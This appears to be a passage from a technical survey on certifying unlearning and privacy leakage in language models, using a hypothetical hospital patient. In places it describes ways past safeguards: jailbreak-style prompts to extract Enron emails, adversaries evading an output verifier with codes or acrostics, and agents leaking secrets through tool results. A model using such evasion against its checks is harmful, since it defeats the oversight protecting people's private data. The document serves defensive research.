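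*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats the randomness in a model's answers separately from the randomness in the choice of prompts. For each prompt, the program explores possible answers in order of probability and keeps separate totals of the probabilities of those that violate a rule and those that don't. The remaining, unexplored probability is the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the chance of a violation, so the result for one prompt needs no confidence level. The program then repeats this for randomly drawn prompts and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts.

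The method was tested on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, none of them unlearned. The prompts asked for email addresses from the Enron collection and included instructions designed to break the models' safeguards. For each model, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of such prompts had more than a 10% chance of producing an Enron address. This is a lower limit on risk, because unresolved prompts counted as not risky. A hospital needs an upper limit, so it would have to count them as risky. If all 300 of its sampled prompts turned out safe, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the prompt distribution is risky. The method requires the model's next-token probabilities and takes a lot of computation for long answers. The email test allowed only 16 tokens per answer.

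In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers in a similar way but compute only a lower bound on their probability. With about 1,000 generated tokens per test, they proved that Llama 3.2 3B could give harmful answers to prompts for which ordinary sampling had found none. In most cases, the lower bound was below one in a million. Such a search can refute a claim that a model never leaks, but it can't show that leaks are rare.

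None of these bounds covers an attacker who searches for the worst prompt. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) attempts such a bound for image generators. It combines four sampling bounds with a joint error of 1%, but covers only adversarial prompts within a region of the model's internal representations that a separate classifier associates with the unwanted concept. For a model before unlearning, the bound on violent images was 73.7%. There appears to be no comparable bound for unlearned language models.

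### Independent answers and unchanged settings

The formulas hold only for independent answers. If a server stores answers and returns each one four times, 1,024 answers contain only 256 independent draws, and the limit after a clean test is 1.16% instead of 0.29%. Asking the same question repeatedly within one conversation also breaks independence, because each answer becomes part of the next prompt. The hospital also has to fix the number of answers before testing starts. Nazeri and colleagues show that the bounds jump whenever a new harmful answer appears, so a tester who decides when to stop based on the results so far gets a limit that is too low more often than α allows.

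Decoding settings can change the result. Raising the temperature, one such setting, makes improbable tokens more likely. For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

Scholten and colleagues sampled answers of 64 tokens with top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. Suppose the model starts its answer about Keller with a harmless word 96% of the time and with the name of her disease 4% of the time. This setting would always exclude the disease, so no number of samples would reveal the problem. Without the cut-off, one answer in 25 would leak it. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, evaluates the same privacy properties over a Llama model's wider output distribution and under its default decoding. The average intervals did not overlap: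 0.39 to 0.90 for the wider distribution and 0.94 to 0.99 for default decoding. The hospital can enforce the tested settings while it runs the model itself, but anyone with a copy of the parameters can choose others.

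## How leakage grows over repeated queries

A bound on the leak probability of a single answer says little about a user who keeps asking. If each answer leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k answers leaks is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a text, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5% over 100 answers and 63% over 1,000. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) addresses the reverse question of how many queries an ordinary user needs to extract a text with a chosen probability. At the same 0.1% rate, the user needs 693 queries for an even chance and 2,995 for a 95% chance.

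### What a clean test still allows

Suppose the hospital samples n answers to its prompt about Anna Keller and finds no leak. The Clopper-Pearson bound then limits p to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. Putting this into the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of a leak in the next k answers:

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

When the hospital expects to give as many answers as it tested (k = n), the upper limit on the chance of a leak is 95%, however large the test was. After 1,024 clean test answers, for example, the hospital can't rule out a 95% chance of a leak in the next 1,024. For the next 100 answers, the limit is 25%. To bring the limit below 1%, the hospital needs about 298 clean test answers for every answer it expects to give.

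The 95% figure is a worst case rather than a prediction. If each answer leaks independently with probability p, the probability that a model passes a test of n answers and then leaks within the next n is (1 − p)^n · (1 − (1 − p)^n), which is at most 25% for any p.

Users also ask different questions. With leak probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pₖ). After a test of 400 prompts with 1,024 answers each found no leaks, the joint limit was 0.87% per prompt. For someone who asks all 400 questions once, these limits allow up to a 97% chance of at least one leak. The hospital can get a much lower limit from the same data by treating one answer to each of the 400 questions as a single round. It then has 1,024 rounds without a leak, so the chance of a leak in the next round is at most 0.29%.

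### Measuring the worst of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose leak@k, the expected leakage score of the most revealing answer among k sampled answers to one question. If S₁, …, Sₖ are the scores, each between 0 and 1, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

With a yes-or-no detector, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k again. Benchmarks report the average over many questions.

To estimate it, a tester samples n answers, with n at least k, and averages the highest score over every possible selection of k of them. With the scores sorted from s₁ (lowest) to sₙ (highest) and s₀ = 0, this average is

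Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)), summed over j = 1, …, n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second factor is the share of selections that include at least one of the answers ranked j or higher.

Suppose five answers about Keller score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, and the formula gives

0.2 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.59

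The same answers give 0.34 for k = 1 and 0.77 for k = 3.

The estimator is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions of the test), but it has no confidence bound. If all 200 answers to a question are clean, the estimate of leak@128 is zero, although the true value could be as high as 85% at 95% confidence.

An average over many questions is steadier. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated an evaluation of 400 questions 25 times, leak@128 averaged 0.830 with a standard deviation of 0.007. A tester could also put a confidence bound on such an average using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. For 400 questions, adding 0.061 to the estimate gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, though this would be only a marginal guarantee.

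### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 400 TOFU questions from versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They set temperature and top-p to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The detector was a separate language model that decides whether an answer implies the correct one. The table shows the estimated leak@k:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
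|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

Within 128 attempts, 74.5% of questions leaked under NPO. Nearly all would have leaked if each question had leaked in 20.6% of answers, the average rate, but the rate varies widely between questions. Questions that NPO answered correctly under greedy decoding leaked in 62% of samples, and the others in 11%. The entropy penalty that Scholten and colleagues proposed didn't help here.

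Testing with one answer per question can also rank unlearning methods in the wrong order. LoUK leaks less than half as often as the NPO variant BLUR-NPO at k = 1, but more often at k = 128. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal for RMU. Its standard TOFU score was 17.4%, below the original model's 26.7%, but its leak@64 was 96.7%, above the original's 84.3%. RMU may make answers more varied, which gives the model more chances to hit the right one.

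RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, trains against the leaks it finds. After an initial round of unlearning, it samples 20 answers to each forget question, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and unlearns again, three times in all. The version in the table uses GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The resulting model answered questions about the other authors at least as well as the original model did.

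But on TOFU, RULE trains on the same 400 questions and with the same detector that are later used to score it. Its near-zero result shows that, for these questions, it removed the answers this detector recognizes. MUSE is a fairer test because RULE trained on different questions from the test ones, though about the same news articles. On MUSE, with Llama 2 7B and a detector that looks for keywords from the correct answer, leakage rose between k = 1 and k = 128 from 0.15 to 0.68 for RULE, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, and from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model. RULE also scored only 0.20 on questions about retained articles, compared with 0.30 for NPO and 0.32 for the original model.

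Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. At top-p 0.2, the model often has only one token to choose from, so the 128 answers are nearly identical. Leakage on TOFU barely grew with k at this setting, even at temperature 1. At top-p 1, leakage clearly grew with k, even at temperature 0.2. On MUSE, both settings mattered. A hospital could therefore reduce leakage over repeated queries by lowering top-p, as long as the most probable answer is harmless.

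### Beyond the tested number of answers

To summarize how fast leakage grows, Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the curve

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) · k^(−γ)

where a smaller γ means slower growth. Beyond the tested range this is an extrapolation, and it is already too low within that range. For RULE on TOFU, γ is 0.006, so the curve gives 3.0% at k = 128, where the measured value is 4.1%. For LoUK it gives 52% instead of 60%.

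Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why similar fits to repeated attempts often fail. The points on the curve come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and a term that is negligible when the number of attempts, k, is small can dominate when k is large. They instead model how the success probability varies between questions, which predicted results for large k better in their tests.

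No choice of model fully solves this problem. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n yes-or-no results per question generally determine the average chance of at least one success in k attempts only for k up to n, even with unlimited questions. Their data come from mathematics problems, where a solved problem corresponds to a leaking question. For Llama 3 70B, 16 attempts per problem would only narrow the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts to between 0.003% and 7.6%.

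They also derive a confidence bound without fitting a curve. If a is a lower confidence limit on the share of questions that produce no leak in n answers, then the expected share that produce no leak in k answers is at least a^(k/n), for any k above n. Suppose the hospital draws 400 questions at random from those its staff ask, samples 200 answers to each and finds no leak. At 95% confidence, a is 99.25%, so average leakage is at most 0.75% over 200 answers, 7.2% over 2,000 and 53% over 20,000.

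Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to more prompts rather than to more answers to the same prompt. They test 100 to 1,000 prompts, take the ten most likely to produce harmful output, and use them to predict the highest probability of harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method helps a developer decide where to look for failures, but it gives no guarantee and assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones.

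### Absolute and excess leakage

The retrained model in the TOFU experiment was trained without any data on the forgotten authors, who are fictional, yet its leak@128 was 0.622. Some of its correct answers must be guesses, since a model asked for an author's genre may well name the right one in 128 attempts. The questions and the retained authors probably provide hints too, much as retained letters can point to Keller's diagnosis. The detector may also accept wrong answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't separate these causes.

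The excess over the retrained model is therefore a better measure of what deletion failed to remove. At k = 128, this excess is 0.264 for the original model and 0.123 for NPO, so most of NPO's score would remain after a perfect deletion. Matching the retrained model's average doesn't prove deletion, because a model could leak more than the retrained model on some questions and less on others.

The absolute rate still matters when the harm doesn't depend on where the information came from. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are just as harmful if the model derived them from retained data. Leak@k also counts one correct answer among 127 wrong ones as a full leak, but the harm depends on whether the user can recognize the correct one. A thief can try 128 candidate passwords, but an insurer that gets 128 different diagnoses for Keller has learned much less.

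If an observer who knows the correct answers asks 20 of the forgotten questions 128 times each, a retrained model would answer about 12 of them correctly at least once, and RULE fewer than one. RULE's lower score is good for secrecy, but it shows that the two models differ so much that no certificate with a small ε could plausibly hold between them. In the hospital's case, a model that guesses all kinds of diagnoses for other patients but never HIV for Keller could reveal what the hospital tried to hide.

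A hospital without a retrained model can estimate the excess from people whose letters were never in the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. The hospital would score Keller and N comparable outsiders in the same way, for example by the probability of the correct diagnosis, and calculate

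(1 + number of outsiders who score at least as high as Keller) / (N + 1)

With 99 outsiders who all score lower, the result is 1%. If Keller's letter had left no trace and she were otherwise comparable to them, a result this low would occur at most 1% of the time. A high result doesn't show that the deletion worked, because the model may retain information that this prompt doesn't bring out.

Cooper and colleagues found that this baseline can be substantial. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. For newer passages, the rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50-token continuations, the baseline was close to zero.

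Cooper and colleagues also found large excess leakage with little practical risk. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any comparable text in a later book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the novel had at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. They therefore call a text extractable only if it passes both tests.

### Questions that build on earlier answers

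All the calculations so far assume that the user doesn't use earlier answers to choose the next question. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, study attackers who do. They measure leakage as mutual information, the average number of bits that one reply reveals about a secret. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a reply reveals I bits and the attacker accepts an error rate of η, they argue the attack needs at least log₂(1/η)/I queries.

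This can't be right for every secret. A reply that truthfully states whether Keller has HIV reveals at most one bit and settles the question in one query, but for η = 0.1% the formula demands ten. A standard result called Fano's inequality, which Kaneko and Baldwin also use, gives a sound bound for a secret with K equally likely values:

number of queries ≥ ((1 − η) · log₂ K − 1) / I

The numerator is the information an attacker needs, and N replies can supply at most N · I bits. For a six-digit patient number and η = 5%, the attacker needs about 18 bits. If no reply reveals more than 0.01 bits, that takes at least about 1,800 queries, however they are chosen, and halving the limit per reply doubles this minimum.

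The per-query leakage I has to be the maximum over all prompts and over everything the attacker may already know. Kaneko and Baldwin maximize only over prompts, which can give too low a value. For example, asking whether a secret number is 482913 reveals almost nothing at first, but it reveals a full bit once the attacker has narrowed the number down to 482913 and one other equally likely candidate.

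The experiments support the scaling but don't establish a safe query limit. They covered seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The unlearning test used the five models with public parameters, and the attacker tried to reconstruct deleted Wikibooks pages from their titles. Across all attacks, adaptive methods needed roughly half as many queries when the estimated leakage per reply doubled, but methods that only reworded a fixed prompt didn't follow this pattern. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Access to token probabilities reduced this to about 100, and access to the model's written reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

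Kaneko and Baldwin estimate I from below, with a trained network that may miss some of the information in a reply. This makes a guarantee difficult, because a hospital that set its query limit from such an estimate could set it too high. The length of a reply does give an upper limit on I, but that limit is too high to be useful. A reply of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to 1,086 bits, about 60 times what the attacker needs for the patient number.

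## Checking or correcting answers before users see them

Sampling tests estimate how often a model leaks, but they don't change its answers. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers can also check each answer and have the model rewrite it before the user sees it, or adjust the model's output probabilities as the model generates the answer. Researchers have proved theorems about both approaches, and neither requires changing the model's parameters.

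### Redrafting until a verifier accepts

In February 2026 a group at Google, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, introduced a method they call conformal unlearning. (*Conformal Unlearning* (2025) uses the same name for a different method, which applies to classifiers that output sets of labels.) It relies on a verifier, a language model that acts as the leakage detector. For Anna Keller, it would work like this:

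1. The system tells the model to answer the user's question without revealing anything about Anna Keller.
2. The verifier scores the draft from 0 (reveals everything) to 10 (reveals nothing) and gives its reasons.
3. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise, the system adds the draft and the verifier's reasons to the prompt, and the model writes a new draft.
5. If no draft passes within a maximum number of rounds, the user receives the one with the highest score.

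Calibration sets the maximum. The hospital runs the loop without a limit on m sample questions and records how many rounds each one needs. For an allowed failure rate α, the maximum T_α is the k-th smallest of these m numbers, where

k = (m + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 questions and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest number is 40, the system stops after 40 rounds. For a new question from the same distribution, the theorem then guarantees

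Pr[verifier's score ≥ λ] ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones. Its number of rounds is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it falls within the first 95 with probability at least 95%. This is the basic argument of conformal prediction, and it makes no assumptions about the model. For α = 5%, it requires at least 19 sample questions, because with fewer, k would exceed m.

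The 95% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new questions, but a hospital calibrates only once. With 99 calibration questions, there is up to a 5% chance that the true acceptance rate is below 91%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also describe a stricter calibration, which accepts a maximum only if it passes a statistical test. Their example test uses Hoeffding's inequality and needs 600 questions to certify a 95% acceptance rate at 95% confidence, even if all of them succeed. An exact binomial test needs only 59 in that case. The resulting guarantee still averages over prompts, although they call it worst-case.

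The fifth step is a poor choice for a safety-critical use, because it releases a draft that the verifier has rejected. A hospital could send a fixed refusal instead. Users would then see only refusals and accepted drafts, so α would limit how often the system refuses. Any leaks in the answers would come from drafts that the verifier wrongly accepted.

### When the verifier is wrong

Let ε be the probability that the verifier misjudges the answer the system returns. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that

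Pr[answer is truly acceptable] ≥ (1 − α)(1 − ε)

With a 5% allowed failure rate and a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time, the bound is 0.95 · 0.98 = 93.1%. To get back to 95%, the hospital has to calibrate with a smaller failure rate:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε) = 0.03 / 0.98 = 3.06%

If ε is at least α, α′ is zero or negative, so no number of rounds is enough. Even a loop that always ends with an accepted draft gets a bound of only 1 − ε. A hospital whose verifier errs 2% of the time therefore can't use this theorem to certify a failure rate below 2%. To certify a rate of one leak in 1,000 answers, it would need a verifier that errs less than once in 1,000 answers. To show that with 95% confidence, people would have to check the verifier's verdicts on 2,995 answers and find no errors.

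The proof assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the answer. The hospital hardly needs this assumption if it measures ε on returned answers, since adding the two failure rates gives a bound of 93.0%. But measuring ε on ordinary drafts would be misleading, because the loop continues until the verifier accepts a draft, and each leaking draft is another chance for it to accept wrongly.

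Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this effect when drafts are independent. Suppose a share q of the drafts for some question is acceptable, and the verifier accepts 98% of those and 2% of the leaking ones. The share of accepted answers that are truly acceptable is then

0.98q / (0.98q + 0.02(1 − q))

This is 98% for an easy question with q = 50%, but only 72% for a hard one with q = 5%, and more rounds don't raise it. Feedback should make later drafts better than independent ones, so the formula is only a rough guide to conformal unlearning. But it suggests that leaks will concentrate on the questions where avoiding the secret is hardest.

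A second verifier may not help much. In Iyengar's data on mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judge models. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested their bound by flipping 10% of the verdicts at random, and the share of truly acceptable answers stayed above the bound. Real errors are more systematic, so a verifier that misses an indirect hint at Keller's diagnosis once will probably miss it every time.

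### Results and cost

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, with Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier, a threshold of 9 and α = 10%. They used a tenth of each dataset for calibration. RWKU asks about 200 famous people at three levels of difficulty, and WPU asks about 100 people with Wikipedia pages. The third benchmark was WMDP. The ranges in the table cover both models and, for RWKU, all three levels:

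| Benchmark | Maximum rounds | Average rounds | Answers accepted (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | 47–75 | 9.2–19.9 | 88.9–96.4% |
| WPU | 41–53 | 10.6–11.5 | 88.0–89.5% |
| WMDP biology | 13–43 | 5.3–10.6 | 91.7–94.1% |
| WMDP chemistry | 14–27 | 3.4–5.4 | 80.7–88.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 16–100 | 4.3–15.5 | 89.6–91.1% |

Seven of the 14 runs missed the target, six of them by two percentage points or less. The 80.7% rate may also be due to chance. That calibration used only about 40 questions, and the theory allows a rate this low in 3–4% of such calibrations.

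The paper's main result is up to 93% fewer unlearning errors. Its abstract says this is relative to earlier state-of-the-art methods, but its conclusion says it is relative to the unmodified model, which is much easier to improve on. On WPU, scores on the forget questions were up to about 46% better than the best competing method's. Performance on unrelated questions stayed about the same.

These gains probably overstate how well the method hides information from people. On RWKU and WPU, Gemini 3 Pro both guided the redrafting and graded the final answers, so the scores partly measure how well the answers were fitted to Gemini's own judgments. The scoring guide also describes a score of 9 as a minor leak. In one example, the model was asked when the first Harry Potter book came out. It took 21 drafts to produce an accepted answer, which still placed the book in the latter half of the 1990s.

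On WMDP, the model has to answer with one of four letters. If the verifier rejects a letter because it is correct, a user who asks often enough can find the right answer by seeing which letter rarely appears.

The method needs no training and no access to the original documents, so it also works on facts from the base model's pre-training. Instead, it adds computation to every answer. Questions on forgotten topics took between 3 and 20 drafts on average, each draft required a verifier call, and the prompt grew with every rejected draft.

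A hospital would face two further problems. In the experiments, the verifier's instructions included the correct answer to each question, so a hospital that copied this setup would have to keep Keller's diagnosis on file to hide it. And if another company hosted the verifier, the hospital would send that company the drafts that reveal her diagnosis.

### People and prompts the average leaves out

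Because the guarantee is marginal, the failure rate for questions about one group of people can be as high as α/w, where w is the group's share of all questions. With α = 5%, the guarantee doesn't protect any group that accounts for 5% of the questions or less, and Keller would account for far less. The hospital could calibrate only on questions about her, but it would need at least 19 of them for a 5% failure rate and 99 for a 1% rate. Doing this for every patient who asks for deletion would be a lot of work.

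The guarantee also weakens when users' questions change. If no kind of question becomes more than r times as common as it was during calibration, the failure rate is at most r · α. For example, if a local newspaper reported on the hospital's HIV clinic and questions about diagnoses became six times as common, the limit would rise from 5% to 30%. There is no useful limit for an adversary who asks only the questions that fail. The adversary could also request the answer in a form the verifier is unlikely to recognize, such as a code or an acrostic.

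A verifier protects only the text it reads. This is a problem for agents, models that can also search databases and use other tools. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for secrets in six kinds of agent output, including written reasoning, tool results and the final answer. In one test, a filter removed a person's date of birth from the final answer, but the full date was still in a database lookup result. When the secret was in the prompt or a searchable store, agents revealed it in at least one kind of output in 22–86% of queries. If the hospital's staff can see what the assistant looked up, the verifier has to check that too. The rejected drafts also need protection, because many contain the secret.

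### Correcting the probabilities with proxy models

Some systems compare models instead of using a judge. For example, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) introduces GapVeil, which rejects a draft if the original model gives it a much higher probability than an unlearned model does. Other methods build such a comparison into the output probabilities, so they don't need to reject drafts.

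Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, prove what these corrections can achieve. The operator builds two cheap models, called proxies. One (p̂) approximates the output distribution for all the training data, and the other (p̂ᵣ) does so for the retain set alone. Their ratio estimates how deletion would change each output. If f(y | x) is the original model's probability of output y for input x, the corrected probability is

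q(y | x) = f(y | x) · (p̂ᵣ(y | x) / p̂(y | x))^η / N(x)

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and η sets the strength of the correction. This is called a logit shift, because it amounts to adding η · (log p̂ᵣ − log p̂) to the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities.

Suppose the model gives "HIV" a 4% probability of being the next word in a sentence about Keller. The proxy for all the data gives it 2%, and the retain proxy gives it 0.1%. With η = 1, the correction divides the word's weight by 20, and its probability falls to about 0.2%.

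The theorems use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p and is zero when they are equal. Let D(q) be the average divergence, over inputs, between the corrected model and the ideal, which is the true output distribution of the retained data. Dine and Furon show that

D(q) = D(f) + Z(η) + η · (D(p̂ᵣ) − D(p̂))

Z(η) is the average logarithm of N(x). It is zero at η = 0 and, with suitable proxies, falls below zero as η increases and then rises again. The operator can use a simple search to find η_max, the point where it returns to zero. If η is at most η_max and the retain proxy is closer to the ideal than the other proxy, neither of the added terms is positive. The corrected model is then, on average, at least as close to the ideal as the original.

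This rules out harm on average but doesn't show how much leakage remains. A second theorem bounds the remaining distance, and the bound is small when η is close to 1, the two proxies have similar errors, and the original model fits its data well. But the operator can't calculate this bound, because it depends on the unknown true distributions.

The condition on the proxies is also only partly testable, because the operator can check it on retained data that the proxies haven't seen but not on the forget set, where nobody knows what the ideal model would output. If the check fails, η is set to zero, which leaves the model unchanged. When Dine and Furon used weak proxies, the condition failed in a substantial number of runs, and the check caught nearly all of these.

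The guarantee limits only the average divergence across inputs, which is a serious weakness when protecting a single patient. Suppose the model names Keller's diagnosis with probability 90% on one prompt, where the ideal probability is 0.1%. The divergence on that prompt is 2.3, but if the prompt makes up one in 10,000 inputs, it adds only 0.00023 to the average. Dine and Furon state that their guarantee is not a per-example or (ε, δ) guarantee. The correction is also mostly deterministic, so an attacker who knows the data, the original model and the procedure could in principle work out what the operator deleted.

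All the experiments used image classifiers. In one, a network that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into vehicles and animals had to forget the airplanes. The table gives its accuracy on the forgotten images and its divergence from a retrained model on them:

| Model | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 5.0 |
| Corrected with the main proxy method | 61.9% | 0.48 |
| Retrained | 59.1% | 0.010 (between two retrained models) |

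Building the proxies took 4.7% of the time needed for retraining. Given a tenth of the retraining time, five of six gradient-based methods produced models that were farther from the retrained model than the original was. But the corrected model was still easy to tell apart from a retrained one. According to a formula in the paper, an attacker who sees only predicted labels needs at least 15 queries to distinguish two models at a divergence of 0.48 with a one-in-1,000 error rate. At a divergence of 0.010, the minimum is about 690 queries.

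Dine and Furon extend their mathematics to language models, treating the text so far as the input and the next token as the output, but they run no experiments on these models. They show that several existing methods fit their formula. One of these, ULD, trains a small assistant model to memorize the forget set and subtracts its logits from the main model's. Developers have so far chosen the strength of such corrections by hand, but they could use η_max instead. A guarantee for the next token is weaker for a whole answer, because the divergences of successive tokens add up.

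### Whether output control counts as unlearning

Bogen and colleagues write that methods that only suppress outputs arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are closer to alignment, the training that makes models behave as intended. The information stays in the parameters and may return in other outputs. A system may even have to keep the information to block it, as with the verifier that needs Keller's diagnosis. ULD goes further and creates a second model that has memorized the deleted data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise classes methods that act only at inference time (while the model is answering) as behavioural suppression, with no guarantee that the information is removed from the parameters.

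Other researchers define unlearning by what users can observe. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) argues that unlearning can be enforced entirely while the model runs. Its method, GUARD-IT, redirects the model's activations on forgotten topics without changing the parameters. On the smallest TOFU forget set, it matched the outputs of a model never trained on that data more closely than any of 16 competing methods did. The paper also notes that editing parameters takes a lot of computation and is hard to audit, and that storing the parameters at lower precision can undo the edits.

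In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that simple prompts and filters achieved unlearning results comparable to fine-tuning. They conclude that the field needs measures that better distinguish these methods from fine-tuning. The result could also mean that filters are good enough, but Thaker and colleagues don't present them as a general solution.

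Which side is right depends on what Keller wants. If she objects to the hospital using her letter at all, hiding the answers doesn't address that. If she fears that a receptionist will learn her diagnosis from the chatbot, output control may protect her better than exact deletion. A retrained model can still infer her infection from her husband's letter, but a good verifier can block the answer wherever the information came from. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be the better remedy for such inferences. They compare it to a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court, which required Google to remove certain search results in EU countries but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

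Output control also depends on the hospital keeping control of the model. An administrator can switch off the verifier, and anyone who steals the parameters or downloads openly released weights gets the model without it. A developer who plans to release a model's weights openly therefore can't rely on these guarantees.

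## Audits that test whether deletion happened

If the hospital tells Anna Keller that it has removed her letter from the model, she can't check this herself, but an auditor could look for traces of the letter. Finding a trace can disprove a guarantee, but finding none doesn't prove it, because a better test might still find one.

### What a successful test shows

Because an (ε, δ)-certificate caps every test's true-positive rate at e^ε times its false-positive rate plus δ, an auditor can turn the results of a test into a lower bound on ε:

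ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose a test flags 10% of the models from which the hospital deleted the letter and 1% of the reference models, which were trained without it. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3, so a certificate of ε = 1 is wrong. If the test flags 1% of both, the lower bound on ε is zero, which is compatible with any ε.

These rates are over repeated runs of training and deletion. The hospital's one model gives a single yes or no, so the auditor has to repeat the whole procedure many times, and the measured rates contain sampling error. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) accounts for this error by putting Clopper-Pearson confidence limits into the formula. With 1,000 models of each kind, measured rates of 10% and 1% establish with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 1.5. With 100 of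 each kind, the same rates give no lower bound above zero. Even a test that never makes a mistake needs 39 models of each kind to establish that ε is at least 2.3. With five of each kind, it gives no lower bound above zero, because each error rate could still be as high as 52%.

Training dozens of language models for one audit takes a lot of compute, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues also developed a way to make many guesses per run. They set aside 4,500 photographs from the CIFAR-100 image dataset, added a random half of them to the training data, trained an image classifier, and then ran a deletion procedure on that half. For 3,000 of the 4,500 photographs, they guessed from the resulting model whether they had deleted the photograph or never used it. After a perfect deletion, about half the guesses should be right. They used a theorem to convert the average number of correct guesses over ten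 such runs into a lower bound on ε, assuming δ = 0.

For gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retained photographs, ε was at least 79.5, and for fine-tuning alone it was at least 81.5. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method with a certificate, but the certificate's proof requires a convex loss, which the classifier didn't have. These bounds apply to the deletion of 2,250 photographs together. By the theorem's formula, guessing right about 71% of the time is enough for a bound of 142.5, so any single photograph may still be hard to detect.

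An audit of the noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues, whose certificate doesn't need convexity, found a lower bound on ε of about zero at every setting. Some of those settings were certified only at ε = 100,000, which is no meaningful guarantee. The audit used only six large batches of photographs, and even perfect guesses in all 100 runs could not have shown an ε above about 3.2. The result is consistent with good deletion, but it is little evidence that the certified values are correct. Audits also fall short of the certified value in much easier cases. On a convex problem with a single parameter, an audit with 200,000 test runs found a lower bound of 2.5 for a method certified at ε = 10.

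### When a perfect deletion fails the test

Most audits of language models save compute by testing a single unlearned model. They compare its scores on the deleted records with its scores on records it never trained on. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison record. An AUC of 0.5 means the score can't separate the two groups, and many evaluators treat this as a sign of successful forgetting.

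Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested that assumption on models that had certainly forgotten. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts from each of two collections, and then fine-tuned the original models again without 200 of these texts. Since the retrained models never saw the 200 texts in fine-tuning, their AUC should be close to 0.5. The table shows averages over three runs:

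| Collection | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA (abstracts of research papers) | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA (passages from books) | 0.122 | 0.257 |

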